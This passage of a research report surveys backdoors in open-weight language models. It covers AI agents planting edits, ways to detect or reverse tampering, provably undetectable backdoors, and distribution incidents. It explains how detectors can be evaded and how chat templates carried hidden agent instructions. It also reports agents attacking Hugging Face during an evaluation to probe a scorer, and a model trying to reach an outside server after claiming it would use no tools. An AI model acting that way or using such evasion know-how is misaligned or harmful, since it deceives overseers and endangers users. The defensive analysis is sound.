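| Compressing a network without data | 0.21 | 0.22 |

GPT-6.1-sol attempted only 9 of the 13 repair tasks, so its repair score isn't directly comparable with Opus's. On language models, no agent's repair came close to one computed with gradients. The Claude models were no better than chance at recognising when an edit was impossible because the target had never learned the required skill.

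These scores are lower bounds. An automatic monitor gave zero to any run that seemed to break the rules, including 11 of Opus's 77 runs, and nobody has yet reviewed those runs. The rules also barred software for running language models and, on some tasks, allowed only a few test runs. For half the tasks, the reference solution, which shows that a good answer exists, used information or methods that the agents didn't have. Marasini and colleagues did not test Astra.

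Another study seems to contradict their conclusion. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) asked four AI editors to teach Qwen2.5-0.5B six simple tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word, translating a word into French or doubling a number. The editors had Python and 16 examples of each task, and could run the model up to 50 times. Before the edits, the model scored 0 to 3 per cent without examples in its prompt.

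In successful runs, each editor averaged between 88 and 93 per cent, about as good as fine-tuning on the same examples. When Skianis and Likas included runs that the editors failed to finish, Opus 5.5 dropped to 80.5 per cent, below fine-tuning, while Astra still reached 92.6. The editors had an advantage because they already knew these tasks and could make up further examples. When limited to the 16 examples, Astra averaged 81.0 per cent, below fine-tuning.

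The edits were also sensitive to the prompt's wording. Models edited by Claude Fable 5.1 scored only 13 per cent when the researchers phrased the prompt as a question and answer. The unedited model scored 89 per cent with the same wording when the prompt included the 16 examples.

### How the findings fit together

The AI editors in these studies had different tasks. An attacker can choose a convenient trigger and a simple response, and only has to connect the two. An editor repairing a model has to correct behaviour that already appears across many different inputs, often without knowing its cause. Marasini and colleagues also count damage to other abilities against the repair, whereas a backdoor in a classifier can work even if the classifier's ordinary accuracy falls.

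A result that Yao proved helps to explain the difference. Suppose an editor changes one linear layer and leaves everything before it alone. Let Π be the projection onto all the patterns of output, across a set of examples, that a linear layer could make from the inputs it receives. If Y is the desired output, the smallest possible squared error is

‖(I − Π)Y‖²

No change to that layer can reduce this error any further, because the layer cannot use information the earlier layers have not computed. A planted trigger only has to change the layer's inputs in a recognisable way, but a missing skill may depend on information those inputs do not contain. The mathematics repair worked because Qwen could already solve many of the problems.

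Being able to run the target model explains another part of the difference. The vision-language agents ran their targets thousands of times and could correct mistakes, while many of the WeightBench tasks allowed no runs. Wang and colleagues also allowed no runs, but their language task was a choice between four labels. Only Astra succeeded, and WeightBench did not test it. None of these studies shows an AI editor planting a backdoor in a large current language model that generates open-ended text.

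A fixed algorithm can replace the AI editor when someone already knows what kind of change is needed. On two deliberately damaged networks, Yao's algorithm succeeded in every trial, while an agent based on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded in four of five trials on one and three of five on the other. In 18 further trials with the same repair tools, the algorithm chose the right ones 15 times and the Qwen model 6 times. Yao did not compare the algorithm with Astra or any other leading model.

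Skianis and Likas turned the editors' most common construction into a fixed script, in which an MLP neuron detects the prompt's format and adds a vector that represents the task. The script worked nearly as well as the editors on opposites and capital cities, but it scored 38 per cent on translation and almost nothing on arithmetic. The editors did much better on those two tasks because they could change their approach when the first one failed.

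AI models can also help people invent new methods. According to Wang and colleagues, a coding agent helped find the core insight behind Lazarus, although the finished method is a specialised procedure that doesn't need an AI editor. Such a discovery may lower the expertise needed more than a single successful edit does, because once someone has turned it into ordinary code, people without access to a leading AI model can use it too.

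Someone who wants to backdoor a small classifier may now need only its weights, access to Astra and a clear description of the backdoor. For a larger model, they would still have to give the agent a way to run the model and measure success, and check that the backdoor works with prompts the agent never tried. Removing a model's refusals or changing a single fact required little expertise even before AI models could edit weights, because published methods already did both with few resources. AI editors make the most difference where no existing method fits the target, as with the vision-language models.

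## Can a tampered model be told from a clean one?

How well someone can tell whether a downloaded model's weights have been altered depends mostly on whether they also have a copy of the original they trust. If they do, they can compare the two sets of weights number by number. Otherwise, they have to look for signs of tampering in the downloaded model's weights, activations or behaviour.

### Comparing a model with its original

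The quickest way to compare a downloaded model with the original is to check whether their cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from the files, match. If they do, the files are almost certainly identical. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, points out that the reference hash must come from a source the user trusts, because someone who supplies a corrupted file can also supply a hash that matches it.

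If the hashes differ, the user can subtract one set of weights from the other. After a single ROME edit, the difference has rank one in one matrix and is zero everywhere else, which would be easy to notice. But many shared models are legitimate modifications of other models, and these differ from the original too. Wang and colleagues, who had AI models plant backdoors in Qwen2.5-0.5B, counted how many weights each kind of change altered. The table compares each version with the model it started from. LoRA fine-tunes a model by learning a low-rank change to its weights.

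| Change to the model | Weights changed (%) |
|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning of all weights | more than 99.99 |
| Clean fine-tuning with LoRA | 69.2 |
| Poisoned fine-tuning of all weights | 99.8 |
| Poisoned fine-tuning with LoRA | 96.7 |
| Backdoors written by GPT-6 Astra | 0.02 to 0.11 |

A direct edit to a known model stands out against the original because it changes so few weights. Poisoned fine-tuning changes most of the weights, but so does honest fine-tuning, so the number of changed weights doesn't reveal the poisoning. An attacker can also hide a small direct edit by fine-tuning a model for some useful purpose, adding the edit and publishing only the result. Nearly every weight then differs from the original, and the auditor has no copy of the fine-tuned model from before the edit.

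The size of the weight changes may still reveal an edit. Zeng and colleagues advise model-hosting sites to compare each model with the base model its publisher names. They argue that fine-tuning and quantisation change weights broadly, whereas an edit like their Lazarus changes a few weight vectors by a lot.

Tanveer tested this kind of comparison with Neural Sentinel, a set of tools for planting backdoors and looking for them. The planting tool computes a gradient, adjusts the row of weights where the gradient is largest, and repeats. On Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.8 billion parameters, the tool took 300 steps and under six minutes to make the model produce a short marker in response to a trigger. The edit changed roughly 5,600 weights, about 0.0002 per cent of the total.

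The edited Phi-2 behaved almost exactly like the original on eight ordinary prompts. Its most likely next token was the same at every position tested, and the average KL divergence between the two models' predictions was 0.000015. For comparison, two GPT-2 models that Tanveer fine-tuned identically except for the random seed had an average divergence of 0.057.

Tanveer compared six edited models with their originals, and only Phi-2 stayed within the study's limit for changes in ordinary predictions. The edit to Phi-4-mini raised its perplexity from 33 to almost 10,900, so anyone who used the model would have noticed. At least one version of the attack produced the marker in 11 of the 18 models tested, which had 124 million to 31 billion parameters, though some of the unsuccessful runs were incomplete. Three models also produced a longer output formatted as a request to run a tool, but Tanveer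 did not test whether any software would have acted on it.

A comparison with the original exposed the Phi-2 edit immediately. For each row of weights, Tanveer measured the distance d between its old and new values and converted it into a z-score:

z = (d − average d) / (standard deviation of d)

The test flagged any row with a score above 3, and the highest score in the edited Phi-2 was 226. So an edit that hardly shows in a model's ordinary behaviour can still be obvious from its weights.

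However, the same test also flagged a harmlessly fine-tuned model. Tanveer made three altered versions of Llama 3.2 3B, and the test flagged all of them. The highest z-score was 20.4 for the version with a direct edit, 14.6 for the one with a backdoor planted by fine-tuning, and 14.1 for the one with harmless fine-tuning. A high score means that some rows changed much more than others, which harmless training can also cause.

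Tanveer also tried to hide edits from the comparison, for example by keeping every z-score just below the limit or spreading the change over more rows. None of the nine completed attempts produced the exact marker. Avoiding detection seems to make this attack harder, but nine attempts, each with a limited number of steps, don't rule out a better method.

If the developer may have planted the backdoor, the official release is also suspect, and no trusted original exists. Retraining from the published data and code would produce different weights, but Zingg and colleagues describe verifiable training, which lets an outsider check that the data and code produced the published weights. It has worked for models with about 1 billion parameters but isn't yet efficient enough for leading models, and checking takes a lot of computing power.

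### Scanning a model on its own

Neural Sentinel also includes a scanner that can work without an original model to compare against. It puts rare and special tokens into prompts and searches the replies for anything that looks like a command, such as a request to start a program or download a file. It also checks whether these tokens produce unusual activations. The scanner labels a model "backdoored" if it finds strong evidence of a planted command, "suspicious" if it finds only weaker signs, and "clean" if it finds nothing.

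Tanveer ran it on 22 models. It labelled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", but it also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious". No model passed, and the "suspicious" label did not show whether a model was safe. Clean models were flagged partly because rare and special tokens often produce unusual activations in them too.

The "backdoored" label was more useful, because no clean model received it. But Tanveer had refined the scanner's rules on these models, and some of the backdoored ones were variants of each other, so the scanner may do worse on other models. The scanner also depends on the planted output being a command. When Tanveer used a ROME-style edit to plant a different kind of output in GPT-2, the scanner labeled the model only "suspicious", and it would probably do no better with a planted falsehood.

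### Looking for planted neurons

Zeng and colleagues looked for Lazarus edits in the weights alone. A planted neuron needs unusual weights to force its token into the output. It adds silu(g · x)(u · x)v to the stream, where g and u are its input vectors and v is its output vector. The silu function never returns a number larger in size than its input, and a product such as g · x can't exceed the lengths of the two vectors multiplied together. The length of the neuron's contribution is therefore at most

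‖g‖ × ‖u‖ × ‖v‖ × ‖x‖²

Suppose x has length 10 and the neuron has to add a vector of length 50 to make its token win. The lengths of its three weight vectors must then multiply to at least 50/100, or 0.5. If ordinary neurons in the layer have much smaller products, the planted one stands out. An attacker could split the added vector across ten neurons, so that each needs a product of only 0.05. Zeng and colleagues proved a similar bound for the whole edit, which also weakens as the number of neurons grows.

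The detector combines five measurements. Two detect neurons whose three vectors are unusually long or short, an idea that came from an AI model's analysis. The other three describe the neuron with the longest output vector: how long that vector is, whether it points towards one particular token, and whether the neuron's two input vectors point the same way. A simple classifier turns these measurements into a probability that someone has edited the model.

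The researchers used 114 Lazarus models and 103 clean ones. They fitted the classifier on 151 of them and tested it on the other 66. It flagged 32 of the 35 edited test models (91.4 per cent) and 3 of the 31 clean ones (9.7 per cent). With only 31 clean models in the test set, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be between about 2 and 26 per cent.

This is also a favourable test for the detector. The edited models were all variants of the same three base models, which appeared in both the fitting and the test sets, and all contained the same type of backdoor. The results don't show whether the detector would find a BadEdit backdoor in an earlier layer, or a Lazarus edit by someone who knew which measurements the detector uses.

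### AI models as auditors

Zeng and colleagues also asked GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to examine all 217 models. Each audit covered one model and had a two-hour limit. The auditor could inspect the weights and run the model, but had no original to compare it with and no hint about the trigger or the planted response. It could answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined". The table counts the verdicts, and its "no decision" count includes four audits that failed.

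| Auditor | Models examined | Judged tampered | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Astra found more of the edits and had only one false positive, but it never declared a model clean, so it could help find tampered models but not approve clean ones. Opus gave a verdict nearly every time and was right about most clean models, but it also cleared 47 of the edited ones (about 41 per cent), so a user who relied on its approval would have installed many backdoored models.

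In an earlier trial with Claude Opus 5, the auditor found all seven planted neurons in one model and recovered the planted text, but an example in the instructions happened to give the location of one of those neurons. In a second session, the auditor examined the unedited version of the same model and mistook a normal pattern of activity for tampering.

Goworek and colleagues, the Turing Institute team that checked the MIT claims about weight-space programming, tested whether Astra could audit a model by reading its weights as text, without running any code. In the first two tests, Astra received a clean language model and a poisoned one, each with 190 million parameters, and had to say which was poisoned. The poisoned model wrote gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared.

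Astra chose correctly in all 10 runs when the poison had been present throughout training. When the researchers added the poison afterwards, through extra training, Astra was right in 7 of 10. Random guessing would do at least that well about 17 per cent of the time. The team thinks the first case was easier because the two models came from separate training runs and differed much more.

For the third test, they trained small add-ons, called adapters, that gave a model different personalities. Given a harmless adapter and one that made the model lie or run a scam, Astra identified the malicious one in 23 of 32 cases. Guessing would do that well only about 1 per cent of the time. But when the malicious adapter contained a backdoor, Astra did no better than chance, identifying it in 13 of 32 cases at one reasoning setting and 17 of 32 at a higher one.

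Astra did not find the trigger or describe the harmful behaviour in any of these tests. Even in the 10 successful runs, it noticed that some rare tokens had trained starting vectors in the poisoned model and mistook them for the trigger, when they probably came from the gibberish the model had learned to write. The researchers had also told Astra that one of the two models was poisoned. An auditor who downloads a single model doesn't know whether it is poisoned, and these tests don't measure how often Astra would flag a clean model as poisoned.

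### How many alarms would be false

If a website checked every upload with a detector that flags 9.7 per cent of clean models, it would get many false alarms. The number depends on how common tampering is, which nobody knows. We can assume, for illustration, that one model in 1,000 has been tampered with.

In a million models, 1,000 would then be tampered with, and Zeng and colleagues' detector would flag about 914 of them. It would also flag about 96,700 of the 999,000 clean models. That makes about 106 false alarms for each true find, so a flagged model would have less than a 1 per cent chance of being a bad one. In general,

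false alarms per true find = (1 − p)f / (pt)

where p is the share of models with tampering, f is the false-positive rate and t is the share of tampered models that the detector flags.

With Astra's results, the figure would be about 13 instead of 106. But that estimate is based on one false positive among 103 clean models, and a second would double it. Astra's audits also take much longer. If the website ran the quick detector first and then gave each flagged model a two-hour audit, the audits could take up to 195,000 hours.

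The detector is more useful when there is already reason to suspect a model. If one model in ten had been tampered with, the detector would raise only about one false alarm for each tampered model it caught. Passing the test also lowers the chance that a model contains a Lazarus edit, from 1 in 1,000 under the original assumption to about 1 in 10,500.

### Recovering the trigger

An auditor who can find the trigger can test it and see the planted behaviour, which is much stronger evidence than a score. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel and others, 2026), Microsoft researchers used a scanner to try to recover triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner tries to extract poisoned training examples that the model has memorised. It looks for fragments that recur in them, then ranks these by how they affect the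 model's attention and output probabilities. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour, or to retrain the model. The scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models tested that had a backdoor for writing insecure code.

The method depends on the model outputting what it memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model with a backdoor that responds to prompts expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. A trigger of this kind has no fixed wording for a scanner to find. The researchers let the model generate 512 texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. It was an ordinary question about a book title, which would not have activated the backdoor.

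The approach may also work better on poisoned training than on direct edits, because direct edits don't require the model to memorise poisoned documents. Tanveer ran a similar test on two backdoored models, one made by poisoned training and the other by direct editing. The planted phrase appeared in 31 of 39 texts from the first model, but the trigger never did. Neither appeared in the second model's texts. Another edited model, with changes to its token vectors, behaved differently, so direct edits may sometimes leak too.

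Fine-tuned weights can also reveal part of a trigger without any generated text. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that uses a model's early layers to score each of the 49,152 tokens in its vocabulary. In one example, the top-scoring token was one of the four in the trigger phrase. An auditor could then try likely completions. The researchers counted a result as correct only if the top token belonged to the real trigger. They also trained the models on decoys, similar phrases that led to honest behaviour, so the method couldn't succeed just by detecting that some phrase was special.

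An auditor may not need the exact trigger to detect a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that, in the backdoored models it tested, other trigger words could also produce harmful replies, and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. But an attacker can deliberately train a model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* says that the Microsoft scanner may miss triggers made this exact, and triggers that depend on context.

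Activations can help detect a backdoor even when the trigger is unknown. The same threat analysis cites work that used probes on the activations of backdoored models to predict when they were about to misbehave. Given one dangerous case and one safe case, the probes ranked the dangerous one higher more than 99 per cent of the time. Such probes could be used to stop a planted behaviour while the model is running, but they can't show that a model is clean before use, because they give a warning only once the trigger appears. An attacker who knows about a probe might also train the backdoor to avoid it.

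### Finding and reversing an edited fact

A planted falsehood has no separate trigger, so the auditor has to find which fact was changed. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) trained classifiers to distinguish edited facts from unedited ones using the model's internal states and output probabilities. The classifiers worked reliably on two models and four editing methods, even with limited training data. But the auditor has to supply the facts to check, and the paper leaves open how to tell whether a model contains any edits.

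*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces EditScope, a method that doesn't need a list of suspect facts. It tries to read the planted answer directly from the edited matrix. The researchers used ROME to make hundreds of practice edits. They then trained one layer of the model to produce each edit's planted answer when the model contained that edit's matrix and received a fixed, meaningless input instead of a question.

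EditScope identified the planted answer for 99.4 per cent of new edits in GPT-2 XL, 96.5 per cent in Llama 3 8B and 91.2 per cent in Qwen2.5 7B. For relations absent from the practice edits, accuracy was 99.7, 91.2 and 87.5 per cent. Knowing the answer greatly narrows the search, but the auditor still has to work out which question it belongs to. The auditor also needs practice edits for the same model. The obvious way to make them is to edit a clean copy, but an auditor who has a clean copy could compare the weights instead.

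Youssef and colleagues also found a way to reverse edits without knowing what they changed. Any matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered by size:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

Singular value decomposition splits a weight matrix into a sum of simpler pieces, ordered by size. A ROME edit has to be strong to make the model give the new answer instead of the old one, so it tends to dominate the largest pieces. Removing those pieces may remove the edit.

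For example, suppose an edit adds 9 to the bottom-right entry of the clean matrix [[1, 0], [0, 1]], giving [[1, 0], [0, 10]]. The largest piece of the edited matrix is [[0, 0], [0, 10]]. Subtracting it leaves [[1, 0], [0, 0]], which removes the edit but also the original 1. A real matrix has thousands of pieces, so losing a few may matter less.

The researchers tested this on 310 edits to each of four models, removing up to 15 pieces. For each model's best result, the table shows how often the repaired model's next token matched the original model's and how often the repaired model still gave the planted answer.

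| Model | Pieces removed | Original answer restored (%) | Planted answer remained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5 | 1.3 |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10 | 62.9 | 27.4 |

In GPT-2 XL, the largest piece pointed in almost the same direction as the edit, and removing it alone restored 87.1 per cent of the answers. In Llama 3, the edit was spread over several pieces, and removing only the largest restored 5.5 per cent. The method was generally better at removing the planted answer than at recovering the old one. On Qwen, the most recent of the four models, more than a quarter of the planted answers remained.

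### Backdoors that provably escape detection

All these methods look for traces that particular attacks leave. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, asked whether a more careful attacker could leave no usable trace. In their scenario, a client pays an untrusted company to train a classifier. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. This definition excludes tests that need impractical amounts of computing, such as trying every possible secret key.

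Their first result concerns testers with black-box access, and it uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can compute a signature for any message, and other people can check the signature but can't forge one. The attacker adds a signature check to an honest classifier, f. The new classifier treats one part of the input, x, as a message and another part as its signature:

f′(x) = the opposite of f(x) if the signature is valid, and f(x) otherwise

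The attacker can make small changes to an input so that it contains a valid signature. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to see any difference between the tampered model and the original. The result holds for any classifier if secure digital signatures exist, an assumption much of internet security already relies on. But it covers only black-box testing, and someone who can read the model might notice the part that checks signatures.

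Their second result holds even when the tester has white-box access, but it covers far fewer models. It applies to random Fourier features, a training method in which the trainer draws random numbers, uses them to turn each input into features, and fits only a final layer. The attacker draws the random numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern and follows the rest of the training procedure unchanged. Detecting the pattern would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. If they are right, even a tester with all the weights and the training data can't efficiently detect the backdoor. The researchers proved a similar result for a simple network with one hidden layer of random neurons, under a different assumption.

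The first result gives good reason to doubt that queries alone could ever show that a language model is clean. A company that serves a model over the internet could use ordinary software, outside the model, to check each prompt for a valid signature and switch to a harmful answer when it finds one.

The white-box theorem shows that some backdoors are undetectable, but it doesn't establish this for ordinary transformers or for ROME, BadEdit or Lazarus edits. Its proof relies on random features that stay fixed, whereas training a transformer normally changes the weights in every layer. It also concerns a classifier that the attacker trains from the start, so the client has no original to compare it with. Edits to a published model are easier to detect, because anyone with the official copy can see that the weights have changed.

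Detecting those edits doesn't refute the theorem either, because their inventors did not base them on problems that cryptographers consider infeasible to solve. A detector that catches every known attack on transformers could still miss one based on such a problem.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender might not need to detect a backdoor to make it harmless. Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2024) proved this for some simple tasks in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. Suppose the right answers follow a linear function, so that

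f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

for any r. Instead of giving the model x, which might contain a trigger, the defender picks a random r, asks for the answers to x + r and r, and subtracts. If both inputs look random to the model and it is wrong on 1 per cent of random inputs, the result is right at least 98 per cent of the time. Repeating this with new values of r and taking the middle result makes an error very unlikely. The defence works even against an undetectable backdoor, because it depends on the structure of the right answers and not on anything in the model. Open-ended questions in ordinary language have no such formula.

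For language models, defenders have only methods that sometimes work, such as rounding the weights or removing the largest pieces of a matrix to reverse edits. In Tanveer's rounding tests, three of the edited models reliably produced the marker beforehand, and none of the three produced it exactly after rounding to 8-bit precision. But Tanveer did not show that the rounded models remained useful, and one of the backdoors that Dabholkar and colleagues planted in content checkers survived both 8-bit and 4-bit rounding.

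Further training can also help remove backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites tests of targeted latent adversarial training, in which a model learns to behave well while the trainer disturbs its activations. This training improved backdoor removal even though the trainers didn't know the trigger.

Removing the backdoor more precisely requires examples of it being triggered. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German when a trigger appears. The researchers compared activations with and without the trigger and found features, or directions in the activations, that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. Some of these features had little effect on the switch, so removing them would not necessarily disable the backdoor. However, removing certain features from the residual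 stream suppressed the backdoor.

A defender who has never seen the trigger can apply the cruder methods but can't easily check whether they worked, because the model may behave normally in every test afterwards, just as it did before.

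## How would a corrupted model reach its victims, and has it happened?

How difficult it is to get an altered model to other people depends on where they get their models and how much they check.

### From the developer to the user

Developers of open-weight models usually publish the official checkpoint on a hosting site such as Hugging Face. Many users never download that file. They pick a version that suits their task or their computer, and several strangers may have worked on it:

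- Someone fine-tunes the official model for a purpose such as writing code, and uploads the result under a new name.
- Someone merges several fine-tuned models, and a hidden behaviour in one of them may carry over.
- Someone removes the refusals and offers the model as "uncensored" or "abliterated" (a common name for a model without its refusal direction).
- Someone quantises the model and packs it into a single file, often in a format called GGUF, so that it runs on an ordinary computer.
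- The user's software downloads the file, and may later fetch updates from the same page.

An attacker can do any of these jobs or impersonate someone who does. *PoisonGPT* imitated the developer, the first step in the chain, by using a misspelled version of the developer's name.

Uncensored models show how widely a stranger's changes to a model can spread. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) mapped how open models derive from one another through fine-tuning, merging and compression. Its classifier started from a small set of known examples and found more than 11,000 uncensored models. Some had over a million downloads, and one had more than 19 million installs. Users want the altered behaviour in these models, but few could tell whether the uploader had changed anything else.

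Altered models also run on servers that other people can reach. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days studying publicly accessible computers that run open models through the tool Ollama. They found hundreds of cases where someone had explicitly removed the model's guardrails, according to a Reuters story carried by Newsmax as *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026). They could read the system prompts of about a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5 per cent of those prompts could enable harmful activity.

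Compression adds a different problem because the person who tests a model and the person who uses it may run different weights. *Mind the Gap*, by Egashira, Staab and colleagues, describes an attack on GGUF quantisation that exploits the difference between the original weights and the rounded ones. The model behaves normally at full precision and maliciously only after rounding. A volunteer who compressed such a model would unknowingly activate the malicious behaviour.

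The hosting site is another weak point. In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems with tens of thousands of actions (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI later found that its agents had probably carried out the attack during a security evaluation. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. But an intruder who could change files on such a site could replace a developer's official checkpoint, and users couldn't spot the swap by checking for a misspelled name.

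### Models connected to tools

A model produces only text. In an ordinary chat, that text does harm only if someone believes it or acts on it. An agent program, or harness, can act on the text directly, with no person in between. Chaos Labs used an unmodified harness called Pi in *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*, and warns there that most harnesses have few guardrails and some have none.

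Permissions limit what the harness will carry out, whatever the model writes. To steal a password, for example, an agent has to read the file that contains it and send the contents somewhere. A harness that blocks either step prevents the theft, even if nobody knows the model has a backdoor.

Restricting a model's permissions works less well when the harmful output looks like its normal work. A coding assistant needs permission to write code, and no rule about file or network access can detect a deliberate security hole in that code. The code may cause damage months later, on a computer where the agent never ran. Chaos Labs considers a strong permission system better than nothing, but not reliable enough to depend on when the stakes are high.

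### Demonstrations by fine-tuning

In 2026, several security researchers planted backdoors in open models to show how easy it is. The best-known demonstrations used fine-tuning instead of a computed edit.

Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, published her experiment in July. Digital Trends reports that she first trained a model to switch JavaScript coding conventions even when told not to. She then tried a more harmful change, and after only ten poisoned examples the model reliably wrote code with a flaw that lets attackers run their own commands on someone else's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100, and larger models were easier to corrupt than smaller ones.

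A demonstration from the same month, AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, used a trigger that nobody has to type. A researcher trained five open models to repair security flaws. On ordinary projects they only fixed the flaw, but on code from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, they also inserted a harmless line into the repaired function. The kernel's file paths and coding style triggered the insertion, and the researcher had trained the models not to react to other operating-system kernels or other programs in the same programming language.

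In October, the security company ProjectDiscovery used a corrupted model to steal passwords and access keys from its own test project. *How abliterated models can get you pwned* describes how the company fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and connected it to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When the trigger appeared, the model issued a command that fetched a program from the internet, and this program copied the passwords and keys. Whoever controls the fetched program can change what it does long after the victim has installed the model.

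The backdoor worked in all 50 triggered tests, and the model chose the right action for all 50 requests without the trigger. With only 50 such requests tested, the backdoor could still activate without the trigger up to about 6 per cent of the time. The training set contained 125 poisoned examples, and the project cost less than $50. Results were less consistent on a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters. With 15 poisoned examples, the backdoor's success rate ranged from 75 to 98 per cent across three training runs, while accuracy on ordinary requests stayed at 99 per cent or above.

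Despite the title, the backdoored model was not abliterated. ProjectDiscovery chose the title because it believes that people who download altered weights without checking them most often do so to get fewer refusals. The company also claims that almost nothing a business runs today would detect such a backdoor, but it sells security software and has an interest in saying so.

In all three demonstrations, the researchers built and ran the model themselves. A real attacker has to persuade a stranger to install the model, and the trigger has to reach the installed model. AISLE's result suggests that the second requirement may be easier to meet, since a developer working on the Linux kernel would supply the trigger without the attacker's help.

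### Incidents

Criminals have used model-hosting sites to attack people, but the documented cases relied on more conventional malicious software. Many older model files use Pickle, a format that can run code as soon as someone loads the file. heise online's *Hugging Face* reports an early case in which model files opened a connection that let attackers send commands to the victim's computer. The security company ReversingLabs named the case nullifAI.

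In March 2026, a researcher found a Hugging Face repository presented as Alibaba's Qwen2 model. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it contained no real weights, only a 10-kilobyte file that would give an attacker control of the user's computer. People had downloaded it 108 times in three days. The site's scanners had either found no problem or not finished checking. The account's name included "testing space", so this may have been a trial run.

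A larger case followed in May. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (HiddenLayer, 2026) describes a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. The attackers copied the official description almost word for word but added an instruction to run a script. The script displayed fake training results while it fetched a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers. The page reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes.

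HiddenLayer thinks the attackers almost certainly inflated the page's download and like counts. Of the 667 accounts that liked the page, 657 had names that followed one of two automatic patterns. The download count is therefore a poor guide to the number of victims. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account that contained nearly the same script, most of them named after well-known models.

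The attack discovered in November 2026 came closer to a corrupted model, because the victims received a working model. Security researcher Düzgün scanned 3.27 million public Hugging Face repositories and found five malicious ones, according to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT. Two contained uncensored models with a Windows program added to the file after the weights. Software that runs GGUF files ignores anything stored there, so the models loaded and answered normally.

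At first, nothing in the files would have started the hidden program. HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* (2026) dates the two uploads to 14 and 16 November. On 26 November, the attackers changed the chat template, the text that the software wraps around each message before the model processes it. The new template instructed the model to begin every reply with a command that would extract and run the program. According to HeadTopics, the program ran once the software had loaded the new template. The more specific iXBT article explains that users were infected only if they ran the command themselves. Anyone who did so gave the attackers access to saved passwords, keystrokes and webcam images.

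The other three repositories targeted people who use AI agents. Their templates contained hidden instructions for an agent to download and run a script. An agent allowed to run commands without approval could have obeyed without the user noticing. Düzgün could not determine what the script did. 黃 (2026), in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, relays advice to turn off automatic execution, which would have let users refuse the command.

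People had downloaded the five models 2,428 times by 27 November, and 2,807 times by the time Hugging Face removed them two days later. Far fewer people may have been harmed, since some downloads came before the template change and the main attack depended on the user running a command. Five malicious repositories in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, but Düzgün's tool looks for attached programs and suspicious templates, so it could not have found a backdoor in the weights.

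One suspected case concerned the weights. In October 2026, the Canadian company Cohere, a potential rival of Alibaba, asked Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no external tools, then tried to send a short test string to an Alibaba storage server in Beijing. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* reports that the attempt failed because Cohere's test environment had no internet connection. Such attempts made up fewer than one in 100,000 of the model's actions. At that rate, there could be up to 100 a week on a service that handles 10 million actions in that time.

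Cohere could not determine whether anyone had intended this. Outside researchers thought it more likely that Alibaba had trained the model in simulated environments that routinely stored files on the company's own servers, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*. Critics objected that Cohere had steered the model in follow-up tests by typing the start of a network command for it to complete. Cohere replied that the original attempt had happened without this help, and published its records. Even if the behaviour was deliberate, it would have come from the developer, not from someone who altered a copy.

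None of these reports confirms a case in which someone secretly edited a model's weights to harm the people who ran it. The reports are weak evidence of how often this happens, since most investigators were looking for malicious code rather than edited weights.

### Other ways to corrupt a model

An attacker has several alternatives to editing the weights, and some of them leave the weights untouched. The table compares five routes.

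| Route | What the attacker needs | Main drawback for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | A developer who collects and uses the data | Little control over the result |
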